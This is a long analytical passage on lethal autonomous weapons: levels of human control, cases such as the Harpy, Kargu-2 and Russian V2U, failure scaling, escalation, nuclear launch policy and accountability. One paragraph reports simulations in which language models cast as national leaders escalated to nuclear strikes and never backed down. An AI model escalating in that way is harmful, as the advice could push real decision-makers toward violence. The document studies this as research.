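The risk to civilians depends heavily on the minimum score required for a match. Suppose, using invented figures, that a camera-guided munition passes 500 vehicles, of which 10 are military. With a low minimum, it might recognise nine of the ten and mistake 15 civilian vehicles for military ones. A single-use munition dives on its first match, which would be civilian about five times in eight. With a high minimum, it might recognise only five military vehicles and mistake one civilian vehicle for a military one, so the first match would be civilian one time in six. A higher minimum protects civilians but makes the munition more likely to run out of fuel before finding a target, so a commander short of munitions has a reason to lower it.

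Radar signals make a much safer profile than pictures. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn makes this point in an article from The Verge, which Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A child walking down the street will not be carrying a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. Scharre describes a 2015 study in which such software mistook images that looked to people like static or wavy lines for animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but its mistakes are so unlike a person's that operators still find it hard to predict when it will fail.

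### Harpy

Israel's Harpy is the oldest clear example of a loitering munition at level 5. It could detect and destroy radars by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Estimates of its flight time range from two and a half to nine hours. Flight time matters because crews often switch off their radars to avoid attack, and the Harpy can wait in the air for them to be switched back on.

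Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concludes that the last human decision is to launch the Harpy, not to judge a particular target. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, has described the weapon in contradictory ways. In a 2015 email to Saxon, the company claimed that a person always took part in acquiring targets, and denied that any of its current systems had the loitering mode. But its promotional material described Harpies that loiter for many hours and attack radars autonomously over a wide area. The promotional version is more credible because it agrees with outside analysts' descriptions. Public accounts of individual Harpy attacks are scarce, so the weapon's capability is much better established than its combat record.

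### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported on an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, in which Libyan government forces pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. According to the panel, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down the troops and their supply convoys. The panel also said that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

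The panel did not establish that a robot had killed people on its own, although news outlets announced that this might have happened for the first time. The panel's wording does not make clear which weapons attacked whom or whether any Kargu-2 was out of contact at the time. The government's forces were also firing howitzers and rockets, so particular deaths are hard to attribute to the drones. Aviation Week's *UN* found that the panel's footnote cited a single confidential source for the claim.

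The Turkish side denied it, but its accounts conflicted. Özgür Güleryüz, who heads the manufacturer STM, insisted that an operator presses a button to attack, according to EurAsian Times. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) cites military sources who said that the drones had flown to the target area autonomously and that people then decided whether to strike. But İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, said that people also controlled the flight to the target. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as conceding that Turkey had the technology to field a drone that attacks autonomously.

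Investigators may never learn whether the Kargu-2 attacked without human control. As Kallenborn points out, a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks exactly like one under an operator's control. Wreckage could show what software the drone carried, but not necessarily which mode it was in. To settle the question, investigators would need the drone's records or its crew's testimony, and the panel published neither.

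Five years later, STM was advertising the kind of attack it had denied. STM (2026) describes an exercise on 20 May 2026 in which one operator launched 20 Kargus that found, classified and struck their targets with live anti-personnel warheads. Güleryüz called it "the fully autonomous destruction of targets". STM says the drones can tell people from vehicles and choose between them according to the warheads they carry. It also says the targets were "designated", so people may have picked them in advance. A test range also has no civilians to confuse the software. The demonstration is therefore little evidence of what happened in Libya, but it weakens the company's earlier assurances.

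### Russia's V2U and the drones over Zaporizhzhia

The evidence from Ukraine is stronger because investigators have taken the drones apart. Russia began using the V2U, a loitering munition, in February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence believes it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). The drone carries a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, and flies in groups of two to about six.

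The V2U probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this technique in the 1980s. The new part is using a cheap onboard computer to choose the target as well.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. It cites Ukrainian analysts who found that the drone lacked the parts an operator would need to control it. But another account of the Ukrainian findings, *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, lists a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which an operator could fly the drone by video. The investigators may have examined different versions of the drone. A modem would not prove that anyone was in control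 during an attack, but its absence would make the case for autonomy much stronger.

The most serious reported case involves a cheaper Russian drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026, one hit a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, in which Ukrainian experts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that hit the station was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its stored terrain images and the code for the kinds of target the drone was trained to attack.

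This is much better evidence than a single confidential source, though nearly all of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the conclusion. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Even if every detail is right, people may have made more of the decision than "fully autonomous" suggests. Investigators believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the drone then selects something there to hit, such as a propane tank. If so, a person chose to attack the petrol station, and the drone selected only where to hit it. But nobody could call off the attack when people arrived, and the operator could not see who was there at the end.

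### Has anyone fielded the whole thing?

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its forces were testing similar weapons, which select targets independently, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza reported in August that these attacks had caused no known deaths. Most Ukrainian systems are still less autonomous. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets on their screens, though the drones could adjust their paths if they lost the signal.

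Analysts disagree about how far either side has come. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued that such drones still needed an operator's guidance, for example to identify a target. A year later, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* stated that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia had come closest with the V2U. But a few pages later, it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

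The two statements are consistent only if they refer to different standards. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that people give a drone a goal and it plans the route, finds the target and works out how to strike. No publicly documented weapon clearly does all of this. Level 5 is a much lower standard, which requires only that a program select a target and start the attack. The Harpy met it decades ago without modern AI. The V2U probably meets it too, if Ukrainian intelligence is right about how it selects targets.

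### Why armed forces want it

Jamming is the strongest military argument for weapons that attack without a human. CSIS calls the radio link to the operator the "tether" and points out that most drones become useless when electronic warfare, distance or a hill cuts it. In the Libyan offensive that made the Kargu-2 famous, Turkish jamming equipment neutralised the drones of Haftar's forces, according to the United Nations panel. Jamming the link does not stop a drone that finds its own target, though an enemy can still shoot it down or fool its camera.

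Autonomy also puts fewer soldiers in danger. CSIS estimates that one small attack drone in Ukraine needs a team of three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. If one operator could launch 20 drones, as in the Turkish exercise, far fewer soldiers would have to work within range of enemy fire. If a crewed aircraft is sent instead and goes down, rescuing its crew can take a large operation. When an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the operation to rescue its crew of two involved 155 aircraft.

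Speed matters most when a target will soon move or shoot. If a drone has to send a picture of a missile launcher and wait for approval, the launcher may be gone by the time approval arrives. But attacks on many targets, including petrol stations, can wait, and for those the time saved does little to justify removing the person.

Supporters also hope for greater accuracy. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, set out their argument, which compares the machine with real soldiers, who make mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a weapon within the law. Heyns noted that if machines ever did follow the law better than people, armed forces might even be obliged to use them.

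The legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu makes a more practical version of this case in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). A commander can largely avoid having to tell civilians from fighters by using the drone only where no civilians are likely to be. Nasu asks why a small drone that picks out soldiers would be less humane there than artillery, which does more incidental harm. This argument is persuasive for an empty stretch of desert, but Nasu also recognises that the software might fail to detect that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Such failures are most likely to matter when an army is retreating, as Haftar's was.

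So far, most of the evidence for better accuracy concerns whether the weapon hits what it aims at. The drone at Zaporizhzhia may have picked out a propane tank precisely, but three civilians died. To show that such weapons would save lives, researchers would have to compare wrongful attacks by machines and by people on similar missions, and armed forces have not published such a comparison.

### How large an accident can grow

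Scharre approaches the danger as a question of safety engineering. Any weapon can attack the wrong thing, with or without a person in charge. What changes at level 5 is how much damage follows before anyone can correct the fault, which Scharre calls the weapon's "damage potential". It depends on the size of the warhead, the rate of attack, the ammunition on board, the range and the time until people can intervene. For the number of wrong attacks, a simple estimate is:

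*wrong attacks = number of weapons × wrong attacks per minute × minutes until people stop them*

If a faulty drone makes one wrong attack a minute and its crew needs five minutes to stop it, it makes five wrong attacks. Forty drones with the same fault make 200. Stopping them within one minute, or sending only eight drones, would cut this to 40. Ammunition also limits the total, since a drone with two missiles can make only two wrong attacks however long the delay.

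Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons that could use the same sensor and software. One is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, and two are hypothetical drones.

| Weapon | Who chooses the radar | Wrong attacks possible after one launch | How people can limit the damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARM missile | The operator | One, near the intended radar, within about four and a half minutes | Fire no more missiles |
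| Harpy | The munition | One, anywhere in a wide area, over several hours | Launch no more, though they may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Drone that waits for approval | The drone proposes and an operator approves | One for each approval | Refuse the next request |
| Drone that attacks by itself | The drone | As many as it has missiles | Perhaps nothing until it lands |

The comparison shows why the same software fault can cause a minor accident in one weapon and a disaster in another. The operator who fires a HARM can consider whether that particular radar is in a city, while the person who launches a Harpy can judge only what attacking radars across the whole area would probably involve.

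People differ, so they usually make different mistakes at different times, but identical machines can all fail in the same way at once. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The designers knew about the date line but had not found the flaw in testing.

Average error rates are misleading when weapons can fail together. Suppose 40 human crews each have a 1% chance of attacking one wrong target on a mission. They will average 0.4 wrong attacks per mission, and if their mistakes are independent, five or more will occur together only about once in 20,000 missions. Now suppose 40 drones share a flaw that appears on one mission in 1,000 and causes 200 wrong attacks. The drones average 0.2 wrong attacks per mission, half as many as the crews, but all 200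 happen on the same mission. A test of 300 missions would have about a three in four chance of missing the flaw.

Human crews can also all make the same mistake if they trust the same outdated database, as the American strike on the school in Minab suggests. But if they approve attacks one at a time, someone has a chance to notice the mistake before it is repeated many times. A force using autonomous drones can recover some of this protection by sending fewer at once, arming them lightly, limiting their flying time and not running the same software on all of them.

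### When two such systems meet

Accidental attacks are more dangerous when the other side can retaliate. Scharre points out that launching a Harpy is a decision to use force, because it can't be recovered. But a country could send a drone that returns to base to patrol a tense border before any war had begun. If the drone can choose its own targets, the country may also have delegated to it the decision to start the fighting.

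Suppose two countries patrol the same strait with armed drones, and each side has programmed its drones to fire if a targeting radar locks onto them. One drone's radar locks onto another, which fires, and the drones nearby fire back. If each response takes two seconds, ten responses take 20 seconds. All the drones have operated as programmed, and commanders on both sides then have to work out whether their countries are at war.

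RAND, an American research institute, explored this kind of crisis in its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In a wargame set in a future East Asia, players represented the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and North Korea, whose forces included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons, which is risky because the threat works by making events harder to control.

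Wong and colleagues concluded that escalation could depend on whether people or machines make the decisions and on whether people or machines are physically present. Losing a drone gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a ship's crew. The safest combination is therefore probably human decisions and uncrewed vehicles, while the worst is a machine that decides to fire on a crewed ship. They also warned that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly attempts to de-escalate. The wargame shows how well-informed players could escalate a conflict without wanting to, but a single game cannot show how often this would happen.

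More recent simulations have cast language models as national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other in 21 nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. No model gave in or withdrew, though they sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

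These results are weak evidence of how a real government would behave. The models had only the information in their instructions, none of them controlled a weapon, nobody could die, and much newer models have since replaced them. The results matter mainly because military staffs already use language models, and a leader in a hurry might receive advice from one that escalates under time pressure.

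### Nuclear launch decisions

Governments have come closest to rejecting level 5 outright in the case of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join the 2022 joint statement or the 2024 agreement.

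The best-known argument for such promises is a Soviet false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he told his superiors the warning was a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches, and an automatic response would have gone ahead without anyone doubting the warning.

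The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that came partway to level 5. It was meant to allow retaliation even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, its sensors would detect signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command, but a few officers in a bunker would still make the final decision.

The recent promises are political statements, and outsiders cannot inspect launch systems to confirm that governments are keeping them. They also allow extensive automation before the decision. The American wording is the strongest because it covers actions that inform the president as well as the order. The agreement between Biden and Xi mentions only the decision. A leader with ten minutes, one warning produced by software and no independent way to check it would satisfy that agreement but would be little better placed than an operator at level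 3.

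## Why one number does not describe a weapon

A level of control describes who makes one decision in one attack, but people often use levels to describe whole weapons, as in calling the Harpy a level 5 drone. A single level adequately describes a simple weapon with one job, but poorly describes a drone that flies itself, needs permission to fire on some missions but not others, and gets its targets from software in a distant headquarters.

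### One drone, four scores

In their 2000 paper revising the ten-level scale, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided tasks into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do most of one function and very little of another, so they proposed rating each separately. The table shows these ratings for an imaginary armed drone that searches a road for military trucks. The scores are rough judgements, from 1 (a person does everything) to 10 (the machine does everything).

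| Function | With a working radio link | Score | After jamming cuts the link | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquire information | The drone flies a search pattern and points its camera; the operator can redirect it | 8 | Nobody can redirect it | 10 |
| Analyse information | Software labels vehicles; the operator checks the labels against the video | 6 | Nobody checks the labels | 10 |
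| Choose an action | The operator picks a truck from those the software has labelled | 2 | The drone keeps to the truck the operator picked, or flies home if there was none | 2 |
| Carry it out | The drone dives by itself; the operator can call it off | 7 | Nobody can call it off | 10 |

With the link working, the scores average 5.75, or about 6. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a machine at level 6 acts unless a person stops it, but this drone cannot attack a target until the operator picks one. A second drone could have the same average with scores of 1, 6, 10 and 6. Its operator would fly it by hand, but its software would choose what to attack, so most people would find it much more worrying than the first.

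The score for choosing matters most, because selecting a target is one of the critical functions. But the other scores matter too, because the quality of the choice depends on the steps they describe. On the Vincennes, the radar tracked the airliner automatically and accurately, the crew misread the information, and the captain made the decision himself. Calling this a level 1 attack leaves out the crew's error.

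### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. The Board had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them unhelpful to designers. The studies focused on the computer rather than on how it and its operator work together. They also implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission, when in practice it can be at several levels at once.

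The Board proposed looking at each design in three ways:

- By role: the drone's operator, the leader of a team and the mission commander each have different tasks that they could share with a computer.
- By phase: the best division of work may change between take-off, the search and an unexpected event.
- By trade-off: a system that gives more precise results in expected situations may cope worse with surprises, and one that plans quickly may stick to a bad plan.

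Mary Cummings, the researcher on automation bias, makes a similar complaint in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). She says her engineering students take levels literally, so if they hear that there is a level five, they design a machine to level five. But a single mission involves several levels, depending on the function and the phase of flight.

Numbering the levels also makes the top one look the most advanced. The engineer David Mindell, whom SIPRI and the ICRC quote in their joint study, argues that the hardest and most worthwhile problem is "the perfect five", a good mix of human and machine. He thinks keeping people usefully involved takes more sophisticated technology than replacing them with automation.

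These are mainly arguments about engineering. The Defense Science Board was trying to get the armed forces to use more autonomy, not to decide which weapons should be legal. It complained that the word "autonomy" made people imagine computers taking uncontrolled action. Four months after the Board's report, the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons, which sorted them into categories anyway.

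Lawyers may have good reason to prefer a coarse scale. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed describing autonomy along three dimensions: the relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it automates. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied that such gradations may be very useful in research and development. But she argued that they are more precise than a legal document needs and could cause confusion.

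Crootof's reply is convincing for treaties. If a treaty set four scores for every phase of flight, states could argue about each score, and few soldiers would remember the rule. But the lawyers who review a new weapon before an army uses it need more detail. If they know only that the weapon is "level 3", they can't tell whether the operator will see live video or a ten-minute-old photograph.

### What a weapon can do and what its orders allow

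The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700, drones that can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate their attacks as a swarm. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which is roughly level 4. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must decide whether to engage a possible target once the drone has found it, which is level 3. The level at which the Altius can operate therefore differs from the level its users allow.

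In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, operators chose the drones' targets, but according to Just Security, the drones' software could also identify and prioritise targets and set off the explosive without help. Armed forces often keep a person involved because they don't yet trust the software, so such restraint may have little to do with principle.

Permission to use a weapon's autonomous mode is easy to change and hard for outsiders to check. South Korea's SGR-A1, a robotic sentry gun on its border with North Korea, can reportedly work in a fully autonomous mode. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) that South Korea did not seem to have activated this mode. Activating it would not change the gun's appearance.

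It is therefore unclear whether to classify a weapon by the level of autonomy it is capable of or the level it is permitted. The US definition is based on capability, but Just Security argues that a weapon's autonomy also depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. Counting only capability would put an Altius whose operator approves every strike in the same category as one that nobody supervises. If only permission counted, an army could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one by changing an order, perhaps without a new review.

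Recording a weapon's capability, the autonomy it is permitted to use, and what its operators actually do would be more informative than one number. An Altius would be at level 4 by capability and level 3 by permission. SIPRI and the ICRC warn that if people rubber-stamp the machine's calculation, weapons at levels 2 and 3 may be autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". In practice, an Altius could be close to level 5 if its operator approved everything without looking.

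### The tanks that scattered

The US directive treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", so a swarm that attacks only that formation is semi-autonomous. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Just Security asks whether the drones should be allowed to hunt for them one by one.

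Suppose there are ten tanks that can each drive at 30 km/h, and the swarm needs another ten minutes to reach the area. By then, half an hour after the sighting, each tank could be up to 15 km from where it started, anywhere in a circle of about 707 square kilometres. The commander launched the swarm against ten particular tanks, but on arrival the drones have only a description and an area. If a second enemy unit is nearby, or both armies use the same model of tank, the drones may be unable to tell which tanks belonged to the formation.

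Whether the commander's choice still holds depends mostly on tracking. If a reconnaissance drone followed six of the tanks and passed on their positions, the swarm could attack those six as the commander intended. To attack the other four, it would have to search for anything that looked like a tank and choose among what it found, which is level 5. The swarm's level would have changed because the enemy moved the tanks, even though its software and orders stayed the same.

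An enemy tank is normally a lawful target wherever it is, which is the best argument for letting the drones continue. But the commander estimated the civilian harm from attacking the formation at its original position. One tank may now be next to a farmhouse, and the crew of another may have climbed out to surrender. It is also unclear whether the commander would be responsible if such an attack broke the law.

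A careful order could settle much of this in advance, for instance by limiting attacks to tanks that someone has tracked continuously and otherwise requiring the drones to request new instructions or fly home. The directive does not specify how tightly an operator must define a group, and Just Security has called on the Pentagon to clarify this.

### When software in a headquarters picks the target

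Suppose a program in a headquarters finds a truck in satellite images, selects it as a target and sends the coordinates to a missile, which flies there and explodes. Judged by itself, the missile is at level 1, since it only attacks a target that something else has chosen. But if nobody approved the target, the attack as a whole is at level 5.

For this reason, CSIS proposes that the US definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or "running as the software that commands one". The current definition depends on what the human does and could already include command software, but people usually apply it to the drone or missile.

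Volunteers began Ukraine's Delta software in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. It also helps to coordinate a force that uses around 400 types of drone. CSIS expects software of this kind to soon choose targets and direct attacks without an operator, but Pentagon policy still requires people to select the targets that Maven helps them find.

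The proposal is sound for the missile in the example, but CSIS describes its scope in two ways. Its formal definition requires an agent that selects and engages targets. CSIS then says the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that only ranks intelligence reports or plans a drone's route. The formal definition is better because it separates software that attacks from software that advises, although the advice can still shape a person's choice.

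Even the formal definition might not cover an attack split among several programs. Just Security discusses "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in many steps. One agent might find the truck, another might choose a weapon and a third might send the order to fire. No single agent would both select and engage the target, so a reviewer would have to assess the whole chain, from the first sensor to the explosion, and ask where a person could have refused.

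### Limits on targets, place and time

A level also leaves out most of what people decide before the weapon starts searching. SIPRI and the ICRC therefore combine human supervision with limits on the weapon and its surroundings. Each limit makes the user less uncertain about what the weapon will attack, when and where. The table applies their limits to a drone that searches for and attacks military vehicles.

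| Limit on | Example | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Attack tanks but not trucks | The crew of a tank may be surrendering |
| Place | Stay inside a box 2 km wide | A school bus may drive into the box |
| Duration | Search for ten minutes, then return | The situation may change in the ninth minute |
| Effects | Carry one small warhead | Someone may be standing beside the tank |
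| Environment | Search only where soldiers have set up barriers and warnings | Civilians may miss or ignore the warnings |
| Malfunction | Shut down or return after leaving the box | The fault may affect navigation, so the drone does not know that it has left |

Several of these limits work best together. A munition that flies at 100 km/h for six minutes can reach any point within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometres. In 12 minutes, it can reach about 1,257 square kilometres. Doubling the flying time quadruples the area that the user has to know about, unless another limit confines the munition to a smaller area.

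Supervision remains part of the combination, but it takes many people. SIPRI and the ICRC cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run uncrewed vehicles safely:

*people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer*

For 20 drones with one payload each, this rule of thumb gives 41 people. In the Turkish exercise with the Kargu-2, one operator launched 20. The rule can't prove that the exercise was unsafe, but one person could hardly have watched 20 drones and the ground around each of them. Much of the control in such an attack must come from the targets, area and time limit that people set beforehand.

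SIPRI and the ICRC expect most situations to require all three forms of control: limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and human supervision. If an enemy is likely to jam the radio link needed for supervision, the limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to be stricter. Supervision might be unnecessary in a few cases where the weapon attacks only objects and its user can be reasonably certain that no protected people or objects are at risk. When the weapon is used against people, some form of human supervision or direct control is likely always necessary, because a person's legal status can change at any moment.

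Experts at a 2019 workshop worked through imaginary attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination was likely to suit every case. This makes the approach flexible, but it gives a commander little help in deciding whether a particular attack is allowed.

### A required level for each mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini use if-then rules to turn such considerations into a required level of human control for each mission. They use Sharkey's five levels, with small changes.

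By default, they require level 1 or 2. States could permit less control only by agreeing on an exception for particular weapons and uses. The table lists the suggested exceptions.

| If the mission is | then people need at least |
| --- | --- |
| Anything that no agreed exception covers | Level 2 |
| An attack on a known target that people chose during planning | Level 3 |
| An attack on people or crewed vehicles in a place without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas | Level 3 |
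| Purely defensive, such as shooting down shells and missiles aimed at a base | Level 4 |

At level 3, the operator attacking a planned target confirms that nothing has changed since people chose it. For an attack in the desert, the operator checks whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. The defensive exception covers the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS when they protect people from incoming fire. Amoroso and Tamburrini later narrowed the exception to defences against objects, which would exclude a sentry gun that shoots at people. Loitering, learned behaviour and operating in a swarm all make a weapon harder to predict, so they count strongly in favour of returning to level 1 or 2.

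They reject level 5 unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target clearly belongs to a person. Two cases show how tight the limits must be.

In one example, an operator identifies a line of enemy tanks and fires a salvo of missiles at it. The missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini place this attack at level 1, although it sounds like level 5 because each missile seems to choose its own target. The operator's order was to destroy that specific line of tanks, and it makes little difference which missile hits which tank.

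The other case is the British Brimstone missile. In one mode, an operator marks a "kill box" on the ground, and the missile searches it and attacks a target it finds there. The missile can't loiter, so the operator needs good reason to think the box contains a valid target. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case, but they would not make an exception for it, because the missile rather than the operator appears to choose the target. An early Brimstone could work only autonomously, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

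The case of the scattered tanks falls between these two. The swarm resembles the salvo at takeoff, and a Brimstone searching a box once it loses track of the formation. Under these rules, the swarm would then have to stop and let a person choose again.

The rules are more practical than a single verdict on each level, but they have weaknesses. A level 3 check is useful only if the operator has current information and time to examine it, so Amoroso and Tamburrini also call for training and for machines that can explain their suggestions. They admit that current AI often can't do this. The default could also make a treaty harder to negotiate. Until states agreed on exceptions, it would forbid the automatic mode of guns that many navies already own, so states with such guns would probably want the exceptions settled before they signed.

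Enforcement would be difficult because outside observers can't see which mode a weapon is permitted to use. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann to have states keep records of every engagement. A treaty organisation could request the records if there was enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. Such records might have settled what the Kargu-2 drones did in Libya, if the drones' users had kept them honestly.

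### Can limits set in advance replace a decision at the time?

The Dutch government has favoured a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work for targets whose existence and location people already know. They think it fails for targets that turn up during the mission, because the state still has a duty to protect civilians but nobody can influence what the weapon does.

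The best evidence for the Dutch view comes from ordinary air strikes. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) uses the researcher Merel Ekelhof's example of a pilot bombing a military compound on a rainy, overcast night. Before take-off, the pilot receives the compound's coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended bombs, and the points to aim at. The pilot flies within bombing range of the compound but does not identify it by eye. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot agrees, and the bombs guide themselves by GPS.

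Humans chose the target and released the bombs, but the pilot had almost no chance to notice a mistake. Umbrello concludes that the pilot lacked meaningful control and that people should look for that control in the military organisation that planned the strike. On this view, similar planning would also constrain a "fully" autonomous weapon, making it less independent than it sounds.

The example does show that a decision at the last moment can be nearly meaningless. But the planners of this strike knew which compound they were attacking and could estimate the harm to the people around it, whereas the planners of a Harpy mission know only that the drone will attack some radar in a large area. So the example supports relying on early decisions about a particular target much better than it supports relying on early decisions about a type of target. SIPRI and the ICRC argue more generally that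 involvement at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use.

Even a decision about one particular building can be wrong or out of date. At Minab, the error was in the target data, so a smaller search area or a shorter flight would not have saved the school. A person with a current picture of the site and time to look at it might have noticed the error.

Much depends on how likely the situation is to change while the weapon is active. Suppose civilian vehicles that the weapon could mistake for targets enter its area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives while the weapon is searching is:

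*chance = 1 − e^(−time active ÷ average time between arrivals)*

This chance is about 0.8% for a five-minute search, 18% for two hours and 59% for nine hours, the longest estimate of the Harpy's flight time. On a road where such a vehicle passes every minute on average, the chance is over 99% in five minutes. A time limit can therefore replace much of a supervisor's role in an empty area, but almost none of it on a busy road.

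On these figures, a gun that fires only at missiles over an empty sea for a few minutes may need little more than good limits set in advance. But a drone that hunts trucks near a town needs someone who can see the truck and call off the attack. Preset limits work least well when the targets are people, because a soldier can surrender in a few seconds and is most likely to do so after an attack has begun.

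## Who answers for a wrongful attack at each level

If an army borrows a town's bus on Monday to carry soldiers to the front, an enemy drone might destroy it as a troop carrier on Tuesday, when it is back on its usual route with 30 civilians aboard. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses a similar example to explain why autonomous weapons are less likely to hit civilians if they attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

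Suppose the drone's maker found in tests that its software mistakes one bus in 50 for a troop carrier. The maker printed this in the manual, and the commander read it. The same strike could happen at any of the five levels. The table shows what each party knew or could have done, assuming none of them intended to kill civilians. "State" means the ministry and senior staff who buy weapons and approve their use.

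| Level | Operator | Commander | Developer | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: the operator finds the bus and fires | Had live video and Monday's report; could have followed the bus to its next stop | Approved the strike; could have asked how old the report was | Supplied a camera that worked | Could have required a fresh check of any civilian vehicle |
| 2: the operator picks the bus from a list of four | Saw the bus ranked first; could have opened the report behind the ranking | Set the pace of work; could have slowed it | Left the report's date off the list | Could have rejected a list without dates |
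| 3: the operator approves the only proposal | Saw a label and a score, and had 20 seconds; could have said no | Knew how little time operators had; could have given them more | Knew the error rate; could have shown it on the screen | Could have tested whether operators reject wrong targets |
| 4: the operator does not stop the countdown | Was checking another drone; had 15 seconds to notice this one | Gave one operator six drones; could have assigned more people | Made attack the default; could have made the drone wait | Could have banned this mode on roads with civilian traffic |
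| 5: nobody sees the bus before the attack | Had no part after launch | Knew about the bus route and the error rate; could have chosen another place or weapon | Could have written a narrower target profile | Could have limited the drone to areas without buses |

As the level rises, the decision that matters most shifts away from the operator and happens earlier. At level 1, the operator's failure to keep watching matters most, while at level 5 it is the commander's choice of a road with a bus route, which may have been made hours before the bus left the depot.

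### When a mistake is a war crime

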